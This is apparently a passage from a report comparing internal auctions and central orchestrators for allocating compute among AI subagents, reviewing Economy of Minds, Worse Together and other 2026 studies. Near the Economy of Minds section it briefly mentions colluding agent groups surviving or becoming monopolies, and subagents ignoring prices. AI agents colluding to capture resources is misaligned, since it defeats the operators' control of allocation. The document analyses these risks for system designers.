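Batch auctions reduce the advantage of speed by treating all orders that arrive within an interval equally, so being a few milliseconds faster rarely matters. The E-mini traded continuously, and the advantage of speed there had little to do with the value of the contract. Kirilenko and colleagues found that over the three days before the crash, fast traders made 34% of the purchases that accepted a standing offer to sell, but 58% of the last such purchases before the price rose. They were taking old offers before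 slower traders could change them.

The reopening auction after the halt was a batch auction, but its effect is impossible to separate from the pause's. Regev and Nisan's simulations provide clearer evidence that batch auctions stabilize prices, although none included a crash.

The main drawback of batching in an internal market is delay. With auctions every ten seconds, a request that arrives at a random moment waits five seconds on average, so a task that makes five such purchases in sequence takes about 25 seconds longer. Batching also doesn't stop subagents from ignoring prices or resending requests. The market in the compute example cleared only once a minute, and its queue still grew from 5 to 170 in four rounds.

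## Market allocation compared with central control

An operator that abandons internal markets still has to allocate compute, usually through a central orchestrator, which can also make mistakes. If the orchestrator misreads a task and divides it badly, every subagent works from the same faulty plan. Few experiments have directly compared the two approaches.

### The case for each side

Qi and colleagues give two reasons to prefer a market. Under central control, all information and decisions pass through an orchestrator, which can slow down or stop the whole system. The orchestrator also has to keep track of more subagents as the system grows, whereas a new subagent in a market needs only a prompt, some credits and a bid. Friedman, in *Postscript to Coase*, makes a similar argument about human economies: hierarchies become more costly to coordinate as they grow, while market transactions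 become cheaper as the number of alternative buyers and sellers rises. Adding subagents brings this benefit only if the new ones can do the same work as the existing ones and don't repeat their errors.

Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge also depends on what the bidders know. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), AI agents traded books on behalf of employees after a short chat about each person's tastes. The agents traded well, but their rankings of the books agreed with the employees' on only 61% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortfall to what the agents didn't know about the employees, which better trading could not have fixed.

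One argument for central control is that an operator that owns every subagent can usually assume that they have common goals and accept control. According to *Market-Oriented Approaches to Multiagent Systems*, the designer of a market generally can't assume this. Central control can also have lower overhead, because an orchestrator reads a task once, while an auction requires every bidder to read it. With a task of 10,000 tokens, five bidders read 50,000 tokens in total before any work starts, although caching the text reduces the processing if the bidders share a model.

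Central planning has weaknesses even when one party owns the entire system. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026), which is about whole economies, lists measurement error, lost local knowledge, strategic reporting and faulty models among them. An orchestrator that asks subagents whether they can do a task gets the same unreliable forecasts that an auction would.

### How Economy of Minds works

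The most detailed evidence for markets comes from Qi and colleagues' system, Economy of Minds. In each experiment, its agents generally share one language model and differ in their prompts, which determine when an agent wakes up and what it does. At each step, every agent reads the state of the task, some wake up, and the highest bidder among them acts. Payments follow the bucket brigade.

When a new agent first competes, the system permanently sets its bid slightly above the highest rival bid, which guarantees it a trial. Suppose acting at some step brings in 10 credits on average and the incumbent bids 6. An equally good newcomer enters at 6.5, takes over and makes 3.5 credits per win on average. Later newcomers enter at 7, 7.5 and so on, until bids above 10 lead to bankruptcy.

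Qi and colleagues prove that the highest surviving bid ends up no higher than the best agent's value, and below it by at most the largest premium a newcomer can add. They assume stable rewards and a steady supply of good newcomers. In their tests, fixed bids worked better than bids written by the language model, equal bids for everyone or bids proportional to wealth.

Agents pay rent periodically, and those that run out of credits leave the market. The system replaces them with corrected versions of failed agents, which Qi and colleagues call exploration, or with variants of the richest agent, which they call exploitation. If an agent goes bankrupt during a training task, the system removes it, restores the survivors' earlier balances and reruns the task. This keeps one bankruptcy from causing others, but it relies on a central program that can undo losses.

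After training, the system switches off payments, rent and replacement. The bids then work as a fixed ranking, and the highest-ranked agent that wakes up gets to act. An orchestrator could use the same ranking. The test scores therefore measure how good the agents and the ranking are, but they are weak evidence of how a live market would behave, because prices can't swing or collapse during the test.

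### Results on five kinds of task

| Task | Economy of Minds | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (Llama 3.1 8B) | 57.0% correct | Single agent: 51.9% |
| Financial research | 60.0% correct | Single agent: 45.0%; agents that debate: 50.0% |
| Scientific research | 8.5% average, 20.0% best | Self-improving agents: 1.8% average, 5.0% best |
| Chip design (energy × delay, lower is better) | 39.3 | Single agent: 43.1; specialized program: 80.2 |
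| Data transfer between clouds (cost, lower is better) | 673 average, 657 best | Evolutionary coding agent: 930 |

Several of these results are weaker than they look. The 57.0% in mathematics is the best result, and the average of 43.9% is below the single agent's score. The financial test had only 20 questions, so the lead over the debating agents was 12 correct answers to 10. Reliably detecting a difference between 50% and 60% would take about 390 questions per method. The scientific test also had 20 questions, and the best scores were four correct answers and one.

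In chip design, a single agent with the same model achieved about nine tenths of the market's improvement over the specialized program. The data-transfer result is more convincing because repeated attempts by a group of agents without market selection only reduced the cost from the starting program's 1,035 or so to 999. The market ran for 30 episodes and the evolutionary coding agent for 300 iterations, but these counts don't show which used less compute because one episode can include many agents' turns.

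Qi and colleagues then removed parts of the system on the financial test.

| Version | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| No auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| No variants of rich agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| No corrected versions of failed agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |

In Economy of Minds, removing the auction lowered the average score by 4.5 points, or about one question in 20. Removing either kind of replacement lowered it far more. The gains seem to come mainly from rewriting and copying agents. Economy of Minds uses wealth to choose which agents to rewrite or copy, but an orchestrator could also do this if it had a good measure for choosing them.

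Changing the rent or rewards modestly lowered the average mathematics score, from 43.9% to 41.8% with ten times the rent, 39.0% with a fifth of the reward, and 40.9% with four times the reward. The best results fell more, from 57.0% to between 44.0% and 47.0%, all below the single agent's score. Training from hard to easy problems ended at about 47%, compared with about 57% from easy to hard.

Qi and colleagues added a generalist to the financial market to find out whether one capable agent would take over. The generalist could use all four tools, while each specialist had one. It produced a few variants around the eleventh and twelfth tasks but soon returned to a single agent, while two groups of specialists grew to five to eight agents each. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the specialists' more precise instructions. However, the number of agents doesn't show how often each one acted,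 so a lone generalist could still have won many auctions.

In the scientific market, descendants of one agent accounted for nine of the eleven successful training episodes. This agent's job was to carry out derivations, but its prompt gradually came to include checks that other agents used to provide. The market may therefore have been moving toward a single agent that did most of the work, which would reduce the need for a market.

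Qi and colleagues also compare their market theoretically with a perfect orchestrator. If every bid is within β of the value of letting that agent act, the market loses at most 2β per step, because an agent overvalued by β can beat a better one undervalued by β. With errors of up to 0.05 credits, the market loses at most 1 credit over a ten-step task. But β may stay large when bids are fixed, because an agent bids the same amount in every situation where it wakes up.

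Another of their results is that, like the rings of useless rules described earlier, a group of colluding agents can survive, and even become a monopoly, if it takes in at least as much from outside as it pays out. The experiments did not test this.

The markets were also small, with 10 to 17 agents, and comparisons at equal computing budgets are still planned (John, 2026, *Building an Economy of AI Minds*). The wake-up decisions alone could use a lot of compute, because each one needs a call to the language model. With 15 agents and ten steps, the system makes 150 such calls to choose ten actions, while an orchestrator could make the same choices in ten calls.

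### Auctions that rely on central scoring

Some systems called auctions are really central selection processes. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026), each agent submits a short plan, and a scoring rule weighs the plan's likely value against its cost. Agents refine their plans using a shared record of past auctions. On search and coding tasks, the paper reports 53% less reliance on the largest agent, 35% lower cost and better success rates. Existing routers, which choose a model for each task, either did worse than the largest agent or failed to save money.

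Fradkin and Krishnan don't consider this a literal market, because the agents don't put a price on their own chance of success and cost. The result is better evidence for asking subagents for plans before choosing one than for using a market, and an orchestrator can also ask for plans.

*Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) describes a system that auctions individual reasoning steps to models and tools. The system corrects their stated confidence before assigning a step, so it too depends on more than the bids. On five benchmarks, it beat or stayed competitive with single models, routers and cascades, which try one model after another. All the methods could choose from the same models, which makes the comparison fairer than most. *Why Keep Your Doubts to Yourself?* (2026) describes an unrelated system, also called Agora, that comes closer to trade because its agents exchange the part of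 their uncertainty that more information could remove, and a ledger records the transfers.

*Cost-Effective Communication* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents bid at auction for the right to speak. They learn to bid according to how much value they expect a message to add for its length, and to stay silent when they have little to say. The agents set their own bids, as in a true market, although Fan and colleagues call the auction centralized. The system scored 84.32% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 91.21% on HumanEval, a coding test. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it used 6.25 million tokens, a fraction of what leading methods used. But an orchestrator that allowed fewer messages would also save tokens, so the savings don't show how much the bidding contributed.

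In *Market Incentivization for Theorem Proving with LLM Agents*, Constantine, Pan and Ganesh let profits and losses determine which agents survive. Their preliminary experiments test whether this selection makes the agents more profitable, but higher profits don't necessarily mean that the agents prove more theorems.

### A manager and a market on the same tasks

Rohit Krishnan, who co-wrote *MarketBench*, compared a manager with a market in *Why Coase needs Hayek*, published on Strange Loop Canon. He wrote 15 tasks, five each in coding, reasoning and synthesis, and tried three arrangements. In the first, a strong model worked alone. In the second, that model managed three workers, dividing the task among them and then criticizing and revising the result. In the third, a market, three models bid for the whole task, a judge assessed the winner's answer, and another model could try if the answer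 failed.

| Arrangement | Average score (out of 10) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 7.2 | $1.69 |
| Manager and workers | 6.7 | $5.33 |
| Market | 7.2 | $1.34 |

On reasoning, the market scored 7.1 points, the manager 5.2 and the single model 5.1. Most of the market's lead came from one probability problem that only it solved. On coding, the single model won two tasks and tied another, while the manager and the market won one each. The market also allocated its coding runs poorly. One model handled nine of the 15 runs, another handled two, and no model took the other four.

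Krishnan concludes that markets outperform managers when independent attempts are worth more than a coherent plan. In the comments on Strange Loop Canon, readers objected that only the market had a judge and extra attempts. A model that solves half of a set of problems would solve 75% with two independent attempts and a reliable judge, without any bidding. Krishnan replied that even a simple market had done about as well as the usual hierarchy. The scores support that reply, but a manager with the same judge and number of attempts might have matched the market.

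### One agent for everyone

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) provides the best evidence for central control. It compared a coordinator, a single agent that served all users, with teams in which each user had a separate agent, across 77 scenarios and up to five models.

One of the four settings closely resembles an internal compute market. Between 4 and 16 researchers share an overnight token budget that is too small for all their jobs. In one scenario, four researchers have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. The agents know only what their users tell them about deadlines and consequences. The score is the total value of the finished jobs as a share of the highest total possible. The table shows this setting and two others.

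| Setting | Model | Coordinator | Separate agents with messaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared token budget | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Shared token budget | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| Queue for merging code | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic appointments | Claude Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| Clinic appointments | Claude Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

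Without messages, the separate agents sharing a token budget achieved only 7% with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. In the fourth setting, group orders and bookings, the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as teams that could exchange messages did.

Many agents in larger teams did nothing. As token-budget teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Teams also spent tokens on jobs they never finished. In the merge queue, they rarely put the most valuable work first, while the coordinator almost always did.

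These teams had no prices, auctions or budgets of their own, so the experiment doesn't show that a coordinator beats a market. Bidding might have helped by making the agents compare the value of their jobs. But an agent that never acts wouldn't submit a bid either. Opus 5 agents in the merge queue also did about as well as a team with a leader once they knew the priority order, and a ranked list is much simpler than a market.

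The coordinator's lead also depended on the agents' instructions. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told each separate agent to insist on same-day appointments, use information from other callers and book before ending the call. The Opus 5 team's success rate rose to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. The coordinator did not receive these added instructions and might also have improved with them.

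### What the comparisons leave out

A fair comparison would give an orchestrator the same subagents, judge and number of attempts as the market, and count every token used for bidding and assessment. Economy of Minds mostly compares its system with single agents and other multi-agent methods. Gemp and colleagues compared their market with a prompted controller on mathematics problems, and the market did only slightly better.

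The experiments were also too short and small to reveal some slower failures. A slightly more profitable strategy may need hundreds of rounds to crowd out the others, and a market that trains for 30 tasks would end long before that. Because bids were fixed, agents also couldn't learn to shade their bids or start price wars, so the success of Economy of Minds is weak evidence about markets whose agents adjust their bids.

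None of these comparisons tested delayed prices, colluding bidders or a sudden loss of supply. *Agent Bazaar* and Ng and Shen tested markets under stress but did not test an orchestrator under the same conditions. Comparisons should test both, because an orchestrator can also act on old load figures or send too many requests to one server.

### Mixed designs

An operator can keep separate subagents and add a leader. Paliskara and colleagues did this in the token-budget setting with an extra agent that had no jobs of its own. In some versions the leader only gave advice, and in others it alone could start or stop jobs. Every version beat the leaderless teams at every size. Leaders told to rank jobs by value also beat the coordinator when there were four or eight users, but not when there were sixteen. The coordinator had to handle every user's request in one context, while the leader could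 leave the details to the other agents.

A leader doesn't help if the lack of one isn't the problem. In the group-order setting, agents often placed the order before reading a message about someone's request. When Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed Opus 5 episodes, 45.5% succeeded without any change, 47.4% succeeded when only a leader could place the order, and 73.1% succeeded when the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. An internal market could similarly reject bids based on outdated prices.

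A system can also use a market at some times and central control at others. Economy of Minds trains its agents in a market and then uses a fixed ranking. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* proposes models that use ordinary centralized training by default and use a market only when a change in the network's structure seems worthwhile. A fixed arrangement takes less compute to run between reorganizations, but it becomes outdated if the tasks change.

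The operator could also have the orchestrator assign small tasks directly and auction large ones. Suppose five subagents each spend 0.02 credits preparing a bid, for a total of 0.10. To cover that, the auction has to raise the chance of success over the orchestrator's usual choice by 10 percentage points for a task worth 1 credit, but by only half a point for a task worth 20 credits.

A controller can also limit how much of the system depends on the market. Tomašev and colleagues discuss agent economies inside a deliberately designed "sandbox", with auctions as one way to share resources fairly. For example, the controller could assign 80 of every 100 processor slices by priority and auction the other 20. A failed auction would misallocate at most a fifth of the compute, and the controller could still learn something about unmet demand from the price. But the smaller market would be less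 stable, because a new request for five slices would equal 25% of the supply on sale instead of 5%.
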